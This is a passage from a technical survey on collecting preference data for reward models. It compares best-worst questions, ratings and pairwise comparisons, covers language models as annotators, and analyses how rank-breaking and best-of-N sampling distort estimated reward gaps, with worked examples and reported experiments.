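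A comparison with some outside measure avoids this problem. Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, collected best-worst answers about four qualities of 1,040 words. They checked how well the scores predicted the time other people take to recognize each word, and compared this with ratings from earlier studies. (For the age at which people learn a word, the earlier participants had typed in a number.)

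| Quality | Correlation with recognition time, best-worst | Same, earlier format |
|---|---|---|
| Age at which people learn the word | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Emotional arousal | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Concreteness | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Pleasantness | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The table ignores the sign of the correlations. Only the first two differences were statistically reliable, and the advantage for arousal disappeared once Hollis and Westbury controlled for other word properties, such as length and frequency. Best-worst scores for concreteness did better in a second task, in which people decided whether a word was concrete or abstract.

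For pleasantness, best-worst questions did better with up to four answers per word, the two formats tied at eight, and ratings did better at 16. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that best-worst questions did better even with plenty of data when they studied sentiment, which is nearly the same quality as pleasantness. The studies judged the formats by different measures, and more repeatable scores do not necessarily predict better.

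Better predictions also do not prove that a format measures the intended quality better. Hollis and Westbury also compared the estimated learning ages with evidence of when children know the words, such as vocabulary tests, and the two formats did equally well. Their best-worst estimates correlated more strongly with word length, which could be a bias or a real pattern.

Best-worst questions also get more consistent answers when repeated than a full ranking does, though they take longer. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, about 100 people ranked ten life values twice within minutes, and another 100 answered 11 best-worst sets twice. Agreement between the two occasions, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.69 for best-worst questions and 0.47 for rankings. The rankings were least stable in the middle, where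 people changed the value in sixth place 81% of the time, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last.

But the best-worst survey showed every value six times and took 8.6 minutes, while the ranking survey took 4.6. People could complete the ranking survey twice in about the time the best-worst survey took. If the errors in the two rankings were independent, averaging them would raise their agreement to roughly 0.6, so the extra questions may account for about half of the improvement.

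The format does not guarantee reliable data either. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024) reports best-worst judgments, in 14 languages, of how closely sentences are related. Split-half reliability ranged from 0.93 for Hindi, with four annotators per set, to 0.64 for Algerian Arabic, with two.

### Language models as annotators

Developers often use language models instead of people to judge responses, and these models' ratings also depend on the scale. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, to judge the strength of emotion in tweets. When it rated one tweet at a time, its ratings correlated with human scores at 0.14 on a sparsely labelled scale from 0 to 1, but at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 10 with a description of each level. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) calls this scale sensitivity.

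Showing GPT-3.5 four tweets at once raised the best result for ratings to 0.66. Asking instead for the best and worst of the four gave 0.78. Seeing other tweets for comparison therefore explains only a small part of the advantage of best-worst questions over ratings. Pairs did almost as well, at 0.77, but needed about six times as many questions to cover just 200 tweets per emotion.

The human scores also came from best-worst questions, which favored that format. Bagdon and colleagues repeated the test on news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 judged all six emotions at once, as the human raters had done. This time the best rating format matched the human scores more closely, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.69 for best-worst questions.

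More recent models can give useful best-worst answers. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 agreed with a human annotator slightly more often than pairs of humans agreed with each other. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 best-worst answers from human annotators to measure how intense different examples of praise are, then compared those scores with models' estimates.

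Recent work on judging chatbot responses mostly compares ratings with pairs or one rating scale with another. *TaP* (2025) chose pairs because models that score responses separately often give similar ones identical scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agree best with humans on a scale from 0 to 5, but that panels of models are much less reliable at judging open-ended writing than at more objective tasks. There still seems to be no controlled test of best-worst questions on full-length responses.

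### The missing zero

Ratings did better on the news headlines because most headlines expressed little emotion, and human raters could give nearly all of them low scores. But a best-worst comparison requires choosing the angriest of four headlines, even if none is angry. Bagdon and colleagues found that the best-worst scores spread out around the middle of the scale, while the human ratings bunched near zero.

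If four responses all give dangerous medical advice, the annotator still has to name one as best. If every annotator names the same one, its best-minus-worst score is +1, the highest possible. As with pairs, the answers depend only on differences between responses, so collecting more of them can't show where good responses end and bad ones begin.

This also prevents comparisons between people. One group of users might be happy with all four responses and another with none, yet both could give identical best-worst answers. Ben's high ratings could mean that he rates generously or that he is more satisfied than Ana. Best-worst answers remove both differences, so a developer can't use them to identify dissatisfied users.

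Comparing different sets requires a link between them, such as the destinations that appeared in several sets of the weekend survey. Responses to different prompts normally have no such link. A response that wins every comparison on a hard prompt may be useless, yet have the same record as an excellent response to an easy prompt.

### Anchoring the scores

*How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* (Orme, 2018) describes two ways to give best-worst scores a fixed point. The researcher can include an item whose value is already known, or add a few questions, such as "would you buy this?", that compare items with a threshold.

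Orme, who works for the survey-software company Sawtooth, tested the second method with 350 people. They saw the populations of nine European countries, then judged the countries' relative sizes from memory. The best-worst scores put all nine in the right order. For the anchor, Orme asked each person whether the countries they had placed first, third, sixth and ninth had more than 50 million inhabitants. The answers correctly put the 50 million mark between Italy (59 million) and Spain (46 million).

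Anchoring does not make the scores proportional to the true quantities. Germany has 4.8 times as many inhabitants as the Netherlands, but its best-worst score was 9.2 times as high. The average ratings understated the difference, at 8.5 for Germany and 4.2 for the Netherlands. The spread of best-worst scores also depends on the scale factor, so it changes with how noisy the answers are.

For preference data, the natural threshold is whether a response is acceptable. It acts like an extra option with its own utility, t. If the noise is logistic, the chance that an annotator accepts response i is

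P(i acceptable) = σ(uᵢ − t)

This is where some of the response style comes back. Ana and Ben agree about the utilities, but they may have different thresholds:

| Response | Ana accepts it (t = 0) | Ben accepts it (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 92% |
| B | 62% | 82% |
| C | 38% | 62% |
| D | 18% | 38% |

If Ana judges one prompt and Ben another, Ben's responses will look a full unit better than they should. But a threshold question limits this error, because each person has only one threshold, while a seven-point scale has six boundaries that people can place differently. The builder can also keep estimating the order and the gaps from the best-worst answers alone, so that the thresholds affect only the level. Having everyone judge some of the same responses would show whose threshold is lower.

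The least demanding version is to ask "is any of these acceptable?" after the best-worst question. A rater who answers "no" places all four responses below the threshold, while a "yes" means only that at least one, usually the best, is above it. After a "yes", asking whether all four are acceptable shows whether the worst is above it too.

The meaning of "acceptable" may also shift with the set, since a mediocre response could look fine next to three dreadful ones. A written standard, such as "answers the question and contains no false claims", should reduce both this drift and the differences between annotators. *Measurement and control of bias in patient reported outcomes* suggests, as an idea for future work, that less ambiguous labels might weaken response styles. A reference response of known quality would avoid the word "acceptable", but the builder would need one for every prompt and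 annotators would have to read it.

Another option is to keep the ratings and estimate people's rating habits from the data. Grimmond, Brown and Hawkins (2025), in *A solution to the pervasive problem of response bias in self-reports*, developed a model that separates response style from the quality being measured, using only ordinary rating-scale data. They report that it gives more precise results than standard scoring. It could suit a builder who already has a large set of ratings and cannot realistically start again.

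### The cost of reading

Best-worst questions take longer than ratings. Orme estimates that they can take about three times as long in ordinary surveys. The extra time hardly matters for single words, because the crowdworkers in Hollis and Westbury's study needed only about three seconds per set of four. *Taboo language across the globe* even recommends six words per set. According to *Discrete choice experiments*, picking the best and worst is less demanding than ranking the whole set.

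Chatbot responses are much longer. If each has 300 words and an annotator reads 240 words a minute, one response takes 75 seconds to read, a pair takes two and a half minutes and a set of four takes five minutes. Choosing takes much less time than reading, so the builder should count how many responses people read rather than how many answers they give.

The savings in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study disappear when counted this way. Three best-worst annotations per term were as reliable as ten ratings, but each annotation covered four terms, so workers read each term 12 times instead of ten. If the same result held for chatbot responses, best-worst annotators would read 20% more text to reach the same reliability. The best-worst method would still avoid differences in how annotators use a rating scale, but the builder could not expect to save money.

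The comparison with pairs is more favourable to best-worst questions. As calculated earlier, one best-worst answer about four responses reveals about 70% more about their order than two random pairs, for the same amount of reading. This assumes that people choose as carefully among four long responses as between two, but they may start to skim, or forget the first response by the time they finish the fourth. Under maxdiff, the best-worst question loses its advantage if the resulting noise has the same effect as shrinking all the gaps between responses by about a third.

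That much extra noise is possible. In the obesity survey described earlier, worst picks were less than half as consistent as best picks, even with only three options on the screen. A builder could measure the noise in a pilot by giving annotators some pairs and some sets of four, then repeating both a few days later. The pilot should also record reading times, because annotators who spend no longer on four responses than on two are probably skimming.

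## Why estimated gaps come out too large or too small

An annotator who skims four long responses gives noisier answers than one who reads two carefully, and noisier answers look the same as smaller gaps between the responses. Estimated gaps can therefore be wrong even when the order of the responses is right. The error comes partly from annotators and partly from dataset builders, when they split a best-versus-worst answer into separate pairs or let software pick the best and worst responses.

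### Mild preferences or careless answers

Write λ for a judge's scale factor, which multiplies the utilities and rises as choices become less noisy. The chance that the judge prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = σ(λ(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Suppose Carla mildly prefers one response to another, with a utility gap of 1, but reads carefully and has a scale factor λ of 2. Dev has a strong preference, with a gap of 4, but skims and has a scale factor of 0.5. Both pick the response they prefer 88% of the time, so collecting more answers would not distinguish them. Best-worst questions don't help, because the maxdiff, sequential and Plackett–Luce formulas also depend only on the utilities multiplied by λ. Unlike response style, this problem arises even without a rating scale.

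Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the problem in terms of Fisher information. With two unknowns, the gap g and the scale factor λ, the information in one answer is a matrix:

| | Gap | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | λ² p(1 − p) | λg p(1 − p) |
| Scale factor | λg p(1 − p) | g² p(1 − p) |

Here p is the chance that the judge picks the better response. The top-left entry is the information about the gap if the builder already knows λ. For close pairs, halving λ cuts this information to about a quarter, so a judge who is half as attentive has to give about four times as many answers to provide the same information.

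If the builder doesn't know λ, they need to consider the whole matrix. Its determinant is proportional to λ²g² − (λg)², which is zero, so the matrix has rank one. The answers determine the product λg but not g or λ separately, because raising g and lowering λ by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. Collecting 1,000 answers multiplies every entry by 1,000, but the determinant is still zero.

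This is harmless if λ is the same for every judge, prompt and pair. All gaps then grow or shrink by the same factor, and a developer can correct for this during reinforcement learning by adjusting the penalty for moving away from the starting model, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty. But if λ varies, for example because careful annotators judge the medical prompts and hurried ones judge the poems, the reward model learns wider gaps for medicine, and training then changes the medical answers more.

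If some differences between responses to the same prompt are easier to see than others, the estimated order can even be wrong. In one of Xing's examples, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people find the difference between the second and third much easier to see than the other differences. The first beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 88% of the time. Most people prefer the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit gives the second response the top score, at 1.1 against 1.0 for the first and 0 for the third.

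Such data cannot come from any single set of utilities, so the log-odds should not sum to zero around loops of three or more options. Xing tested for this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. The part of the log-odds that no set of utilities can explain was 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it became weaker when ties counted as half a win. Uneven attention would produce it, but so would pooling votes from people with different tastes.

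The most worrying case for alignment is a large difference between responses that is hard to notice, such as a subtle falsehood in a fluent answer. Annotators who miss the falsehood split about 50–50, so a Bradley–Terry model estimates that the responses are about equally good. An active-learning rule that selects pairs with uncertain judgments would keep choosing this pair, although the judgments give almost no information about which response is better. Xing argues that choosing questions cleverly cannot replace annotators' attention, and that the builder has to help them see the difference.

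### Data that separates the two

The builder needs information from outside the choices to separate the gap from the scale factor, ideally a set of pairs with known gaps. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the gaps were known and each person's choices revealed their scale factor. The largest scale factor was six times the smallest.

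Response times also helped. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while one choice carried 0.0001 bits. The choice carried 0.33 bits about the gap with its direction included, because it shows which bar is better. These results don't transfer directly to chatbot responses, where an annotator may take longer only because the text is long. Annotation platforms often record response times, so a builder could easily store them and correct for length.

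An outside unit can also separate the size of a gap from the scale factor. The obesity survey used extra tax as its unit, and the scale factor cancels out of the dollar figures. For chatbot responses, the builder might ask whether one response is better than another by more than a fixed margin. If the margin is known in units of utility, the log-odds of "yes" are (gap − margin) × λ.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that such margins determine the scale unless each response can be given a number so that every margin is the difference between its two responses' numbers. For example, margins of 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 2 for A–C don't determine the scale, because giving A, B and C the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduces them. If all three margins are 1, the scale can be determined, because adding the log-odds for A–B and B–C and subtracting those for A–C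 cancels the unknown gaps and leaves −λ. A prompt with only one pair can never determine the scale, and most prompts in the paper's training data have only one. Ordinary strength labels don't determine it either, since nobody knows how many units of utility "much better" stands for.

An easier check is to have several annotators judge the same pairs. Suppose Carla's log-odds are twice Dev's on every pair. If the builder assumes that the two have the same preferences, her scale factor must be twice his. Without that assumption, her preferences might be twice as strong instead.

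### Cutting answers into pairs

Most training code for reward models expects pairs, so a builder with best-worst answers or rankings will be tempted to convert them. Rank-breaking, which means splitting each answer into pairs and treating those pairs as independent, can distort the estimated gaps even if all annotators are equally careful.

Suppose the builder keeps only the best and worst response from each answer and fits Bradley–Terry to the resulting pairs. Under maxdiff, the chance of "A best, D worst" is proportional to exp(u_A − u_D), and the chance of "D best, A worst" is proportional to exp(u_D − u_A). Dividing one by the other gives

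odds of A over D = exp(2(u_A − u_D))

The same holds for every other pair, so Bradley–Terry fits the data perfectly with all the gaps doubled, and it estimates the A–D gap as 6 instead of 3.

Under Plackett–Luce, "A best, D worst" has a probability of 45.2%. The reverse answer, "D best, A worst", requires the ranking D, B, C, A or D, C, B, A, which together have a probability of 0.17%. The odds are about 264 to 1, or a log-odds of 5.6.

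Selection inflates the estimated gap between A and D, because the two enter the data as a pair only when one is ranked best in the set and the other worst. D is recorded as beating A only if D also beats B and C, and A loses to both. If an annotator narrowly prefers D to A but ranks B first, the data omit that reversal. This removes most of the evidence that A and D are sometimes close.

An assigned extreme pair doesn't have this problem if a person judges it. The builder picks A and D before anyone answers, so every answer is counted and D wins 5% of the time. The assigned pair implies a gap of 3, while a best-worst pair implies a gap of about 6, so mixing the two in one dataset gives some prompts twice the scale factor of others.

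Cutting a full ranking into neighbours has the opposite effect. Write w for the exponential of an option's utility, and suppose i and j are next to each other in a Plackett–Luce ranking, with options of total weight R below them both. The two possible orders have probabilities proportional to

i above j: wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ + R) × wⱼ/(wⱼ + R)

j above i: wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ + R) × wᵢ/(wᵢ + R)

Dividing the first by the second leaves

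odds of i over j = (wᵢ + R)/(wⱼ + R)

The correct odds are wᵢ/wⱼ, so adding R to both terms pulls the odds towards 1. When A and B take the top two places, R is 0.83, the odds are 5.31/2.48 = 2.1 instead of 2.7, and the gap of 1 looks like 0.76. For the last two places, R is zero and there is no error. Selection also affects the estimate, because rankings in which A comes first and B comes last contribute no A–B pair. Adjacent pairs that the builder chooses in advance and shows to people as separate questions do not have this bias.

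The table shows what Bradley–Terry would estimate in the running example with unlimited answers.

| Pairs kept | How people answer | A–B | B–C | C–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gaps | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best over worst only | Maxdiff | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Best over worst only | Sequential, best first | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Best over worst only | Plackett–Luce | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
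| All five implied pairs | Maxdiff | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| All five implied pairs | Plackett–Luce | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Best over each other option | Maxdiff | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Best over each other option | Plackett–Luce | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Neighbours in a full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The estimated order is correct in every row, but the spacing is not, and a developer could not always correct it by multiplying every gap by the same number. Keeping only the extremes of Plackett–Luce answers makes the top gap look more than twice as wide as the bottom one. The three answer models gave nearly the same probabilities for common answers, but the estimated gaps depend on how often rare reversals occur, which differs between the models.

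### Which pairs are safe to keep

An estimation method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the number of answers grows. Zhao and Xia studied which breakings, or ways of splitting a Plackett–Luce ranking into pairs, are consistent. Their Theorem 6 says that a breaking is consistent if and only if it consists of groups that each pair the option in one position with every option below it, with equal weight on all pairs in the group. A breaking can give different groups different weights and leave some groups out.

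For the ranking A, B, C, D, the permitted groups are:

- A over B, A over C and A over D
- B over C and B over D
- C over D

Using all six pairs is therefore fine, but keeping only A over D breaks up the first group, and keeping only neighbours breaks up the first two. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, that with a related estimation method, estimates from neighbouring pairs are consistent only when all the options are equally good and there are no gaps between them. In their simulations with ten options, using all the pairs was about as accurate as fitting the rankings directly, while using only neighbours was clearly worse. With 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the estimates from neighbours did not approach those from the direct fit, though Plackett–Luce itself fits these rankings poorly.

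The best-worst answer "A best, D worst" implies five pairs among four options, but the theorem rules out using all five, because the answer puts B and C above D without comparing B with C. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives a simple test for answers like this, which order only some of the options. The test is based on separators, which are options that the answer places relative to all the others, with at least one option below them. Here A is a separator. B and C are not, because the answer doesn't compare them with each other, and D is not, because nothing is below it. That leaves the pairs A over B, A over C and A over D.

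Under Plackett–Luce, the three pairs from the best pick give the same odds as direct comparisons. The chance that i is best is wᵢ divided by the total weight of the set. Each time i is best it gains a win over j, and each time j is best it gains a win over i, so the odds between them are wᵢ/wⱼ. The three pairs are not independent, because they come from one judgment, but treating them as independent only makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

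The other two pairs, B over D and C over D, distort the result because which pairs enter the data depends on the answer. B and C produce a pair only when at least one of them is chosen as best or worst. Under Plackett–Luce, the recorded pairs favour B over C by 3.2 to 1, while direct comparisons would favour it by 2.7 to 1.

Under Plackett–Luce, consistent rank-breaking discards the worst pick, even though best-worst questions collect it. Consistency also depends on the noise distribution. Zhao and Xia prove that with normally distributed noise, the only consistent breaking uses every pair in the full ranking with equal weight, so even the pairs "best beats each other option" give inconsistent estimates. Under maxdiff, those pairs overstate the A–D gap by a third.

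In the running example, using all five pairs causes an error of about 10% or less in the A–D gap. With a few dozen answers, random error would be far larger, and the extra pairs would probably be worth the bias. Khetan and Oh also note that on small samples an inconsistent method can have less variance, and therefore a smaller error, than a consistent one. In their simulations, the inconsistent method's error eventually stops shrinking as the sample grows, while the consistent method's error continues to fall.

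Weights also matter when sets differ in size. Khetan and Oh recommend dividing each pair's weight by the number of options below the separator, so a best pick from four responses contributes three pairs, each with a weight of one third. In one simulation, some people ranked their top eight out of 128 options and others chose between two. Giving every pair equal weight made the squared error about ten times as large, because the rankings produced so many pairs that the direct comparisons had little influence on the estimate.

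### Fitting the whole answer

The bias disappears if the builder fits a model of the answer that people actually gave. For a reward model r and the maxdiff formula, the loss for "i best, j worst" is

−(rᵢ − rⱼ) + log(the sum of exp(rₖ − rₗ) over every ordered pair k, l)

With four responses, the sum has twelve terms. The reward model must score all four responses instead of two, but it can reuse each score throughout the sum. For Plackett–Luce, the loss is the negative logarithm of de Palma and Kilani's formula, which has four terms for a set of four and 256 for a set of ten. If the model correctly describes how the best and worst responses are picked, the estimated gaps converge to the true ones, and both picks contribute to the estimates.

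Statisticians turned to rank-breaking because other kinds of answer are much harder to fit. If a person reveals only which option came tenth and which options came above it, the exact probability is a sum over all 362,880 orders of the top nine. Khetan and Oh show that breaking the answer into pairs avoids this sum but can multiply the squared error by roughly the position, here ten. Their other paper of that year, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), recovers some of the lost accuracy by comparing small groups of options instead of single ones, which takes more computation. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) describes the same kind of trade-off between fitting full rankings and fitting simplified versions of them. Best-worst answers about a handful of responses take little computation to fit exactly,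 so a builder gains little from breaking them into pairs.

The exact fit requires knowing which responses were in the middle. If the builder has stored only the best and the worst, the loss −log σ(2(rᵢ − rⱼ)) still recovers the original gaps under maxdiff, because the odds are exp(2 × gap). Under Plackett–Luce, no single multiplier recovers them, because the stretching is uneven and depends on the options that weren't stored.

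### When software picks the extremes

Noise in a person's choices of the best and worst responses keeps the estimated gaps finite. If a program picks the two responses using its own scores instead, the estimated gaps depend on how it sampled the responses.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general result about this. Suppose that for each prompt the builder draws the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response independently from another, p₋. Take any two responses y and z. The data contain "y chosen, z rejected" with probability p₊(y) p₋(z), and the reverse with probability p₊(z) p₋(y). The odds are therefore

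(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) / (p₊(z)/p₋(z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y))

A response gets a high reward if it appears much more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The formula doesn't include how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. If the chosen responses come from a large language model and the rejected ones from a small one, the reward measures how typical a response is of the large model, whether or not people like it.

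Now let the builder sample N responses from a language model, score them and keep the highest as the chosen response. For the rejected response, the builder samples a fresh batch of N and keeps the lowest. Write F for a response's quantile, which is the share of the model's responses that score below it, and π for the probability that the model produces it. Assume there are so many possible responses that ties are negligible. For a given response to be the best of N, it must be one of the N, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. To be the worst, the other N − 1 must all score higher. So

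p₊ = N × π × F^(N − 1)

p₋ = N × π × (1 − F)^(N − 1)

Both N and π cancel in the ratio, which leaves

r = (N − 1) × log(F/(1 − F))

The learned reward is N − 1 times the log-odds of the response's quantile.

| Quantile of the response | Reward with N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 18.4 | 41.4 |

The rewards preserve the ranking of the responses but not the spacing between their scores, because the scores affect the rewards only through their quantiles. Suppose the middle half of a model's responses score between 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10, and a response at the 90th percentile scores 9. With N = 5, the step from 7.0 to 7.1 becomes a reward gap of 8.8, while the much larger step from 7.1 to 9 becomes a gap of 4.4. The spacing would be preserved only if the scores followed a logistic distribution, because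 the log-odds of the quantile then rises linearly with the score.

Every gap is proportional to N − 1, so going from N = 5 to N = 10 multiplies it by 9/4, even though the responses and the scores are the same. The dataset's builder usually sets this scale factor without meaning to. Using N = 5 for some prompts and N = 10 for others causes the same problem as using careful judges for some prompts and careless judges for others.

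The running example shows the same effect with only four possible responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the exact probability that a response is the best of N when no two scores are equal. It is the chance that all N draws score no higher than the response, minus the chance that all N score strictly lower. *BOND* (2024) derives a version that allows ties. If a language model produces A, B, C and D equally often and N is 5, A is the best with probability 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% and the worst with probability 0.25⁵ = 0.1%. Its estimated reward is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, 6.7. B gets 1.9, C gets −1.9 and D gets −6.7. The estimated gap between A and D is 13.3, whether the true gap is 0.3 or 30.

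The spacing also depends on how the rejected response is drawn. If it is an independent random response instead of the worst of a batch, p₋ is π, and the reward becomes (N − 1) × log F plus a constant. With N = 5, the reward gap is 6.4 between the 10th percentile and the median, but 2.4 between the median and the 90th percentile. A reward model trained on such pairs learns stronger distinctions among bad responses than among good ones, even if the scoring program distinguished both equally well.

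### Pairs that never reverse

These formulas require the chosen and rejected responses to come from separate batches. The worst response in one batch occasionally scores higher than the best in the other, so a few pairs have the lower-scoring response marked as chosen. For N = 5, this happens on average once in 252 pairs, when all five responses in the chosen response's batch score below all five in the other. These pairs keep the learned gaps finite, and removing them as labelling errors would remove the only evidence about the size of the gaps.

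The simpler method is to sample one batch of responses and pair the best with the worst. If the scoring is deterministic, the higher-scoring response wins every comparison, so Bradley–Terry has no finite fit, just as when A always beats D. This is the limiting case of the doubling from best-worst answers, because the estimated gaps grow without bound as the noise in the choices goes to zero.

Training still produces finite reward gaps because developers stop after a fixed number of steps, penalize large rewards, or use a model that cannot separate every pair. These choices then determine how wide the gaps are. Two developers who train on the same pairs but stop at different points could report very different gaps between the same responses, and neither gap would measure how much anyone prefers one response to the other.

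Some datasets fall between these two cases. Their chosen and rejected responses depend on each other, but the same pair sometimes appears with the preference reversed. Pukdee and colleagues mention chosen responses that someone made by editing the rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model may be unable to match these datasets exactly. They prove that the training objective favors the rewards whose predicted win rates are closest to the actual ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The estimated gaps therefore depend partly on which comparisons the builder collected.

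One experiment used synthetic preferences that no set of rewards could reproduce, built so that the closest Bradley–Terry fit was known in advance. With 131,072 pairs, the learned rewards came about as close to that fit as they did with data that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The predicted win rates were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that followed the model. If several people have judged each pair, a builder can look for such errors by holding back some pairs and comparing their actual win rates with the predicted ones.

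## Reward models trained on wide and narrow gaps

Pairing the best of a batch with the worst distorts the size of the reward gaps, but a reward model might still learn the right order from such pairs. Researchers have tested this by training reward models on different pairs and checking how well they agree with people or guide a language model. Pairs with wide gaps often help, and much of the benefit seems to come from their more reliable labels.

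### Learning from another model's extremes

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, trained reward models on assigned extreme pairs that no person had compared. (The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".) Their method has four steps:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on human preference pairs.
2. Take new prompts and sample 64 responses to each from the language model.
3. Have the teacher run a knockout tournament. It judges 32 random pairs, then the winners play each other until one is left, and so do the losers. This takes 94 comparisons, while judging every pair would take 2,016.
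4. Train a new reward model, the student, on equal numbers of human pairs and best-worst pairs.

The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts, using an 11-billion-parameter model and half of the human data.

| Training data | Agreement with human choices | Win rate of the top-scored response |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 85.0% |
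| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best response against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

For the last column, the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and a separately trained judge compared that response with an ordinary one from the same language model.

Pace and colleagues had held back the other half of the human pairs, so they could compare adding those with adding best-worst pairs. The best-worst pairs helped about as much, or more. The researchers report an accuracy gain of up to about 2.3%, against about 1% from doubling the human data in an earlier study. This comparison may overstate their method's advantage, because the 2.3% is relative to the starting accuracy, and the gain in the table is 1.6 percentage points.

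One proposed explanation is that the human pairs helped less because many of their responses came from other models, while the best-worst pairs came from the language model that the reward model would later score. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the random pairs also came from this language model and made the reward model slightly worse. The teacher often mislabels random pairs, but it makes fewer mistakes when it picks the best and worst responses from a large batch.

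The method therefore depends on the teacher being right about the extremes. Pace and colleagues prove that if the teacher's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the batch grows. One ε covers the case where the teacher overrates the pair it picks, and the other covers the case where it underrates a pair it passed over. The proof also assumes that at least one possible pair has a certain winner. The guarantee is weak in practice because ε is the teacher's largest error on any pair, not its average error.

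Even correct labels can pass on the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher's score combines true quality with an unrelated error, both normally distributed, and it orders 72.5% of random pairs correctly. Of 64 responses, the one it scores highest would be truly better than the one it scores lowest more than 99% of the time. The two would differ by about 3.0 standard deviations in quality and 3.6 in the error. A random error averages out over many prompts. But if the teacher always favours long summaries, the preferred responses will be much longer, and the student can learn to reward length although almost every label is correct.

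The gains were smaller when the teacher was less accurate, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where it agreed with people 66.9% of the time. Keeping only the best-worst pairs the teacher was most confident about improved the results further. Pace and colleagues looked for signs that choosing pairs from larger batches exploited the teacher's errors and found none in batches of up to 64 responses.

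Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use a less extreme selection while the language model is training. Their reward model learns to predict the average reward for each prompt, then treats responses above that average as good and those below it as bad. They leave out responses close to the average early in training and include them later. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% without new human labels. As in West-of-N, the labels come from a model's own scores, so a consistent error in those scores could reinforce itself.

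### Discarding the narrow pairs

A developer with human labels can also make the average gap wider by throwing out the narrow pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a mathematical argument for this. Most datasets contain one answer per pair, so the training loss treats every preference as certain. If the better response wins with probability p and the reward gap is g, the loss from an answer in its favour is −log σ(g). Averaged over many annotators, it would be

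−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

The two losses differ by (1 − p)g. Lin and colleagues average the square of this difference over the dataset and write it as

(variance of p + (1 − average p)²) × average of g²

The first factor is smaller when p is high and similar across pairs, so they conclude that large, consistent gaps reduce the error.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the second factor grows with the gap. The formula also treats p and g as unrelated, although the Bradley–Terry model sets p = σ(g). For a single pair, the squared error is then (1 − p)²g², which is zero for a tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then falls. A gap of 0.5 gives about the same error as a gap of 2.5. The argument therefore supports preferring wide gaps to moderate ones, but not to near-ties.

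Pairs that add little noise to the loss also add little information. If we include the answers in which the worse response wins, the variance of the loss is g²p(1 − p), which is the same as the earlier formula for the information about a shared feature whose weight is 1.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, used it to estimate the gap in every pair, and trained new reward models on the widest pairs. They then used the new reward models to train three language models with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' responses to 512 test prompts with the preferred responses in the dataset.

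| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, widest pairs | Share of pairs kept in the widest subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

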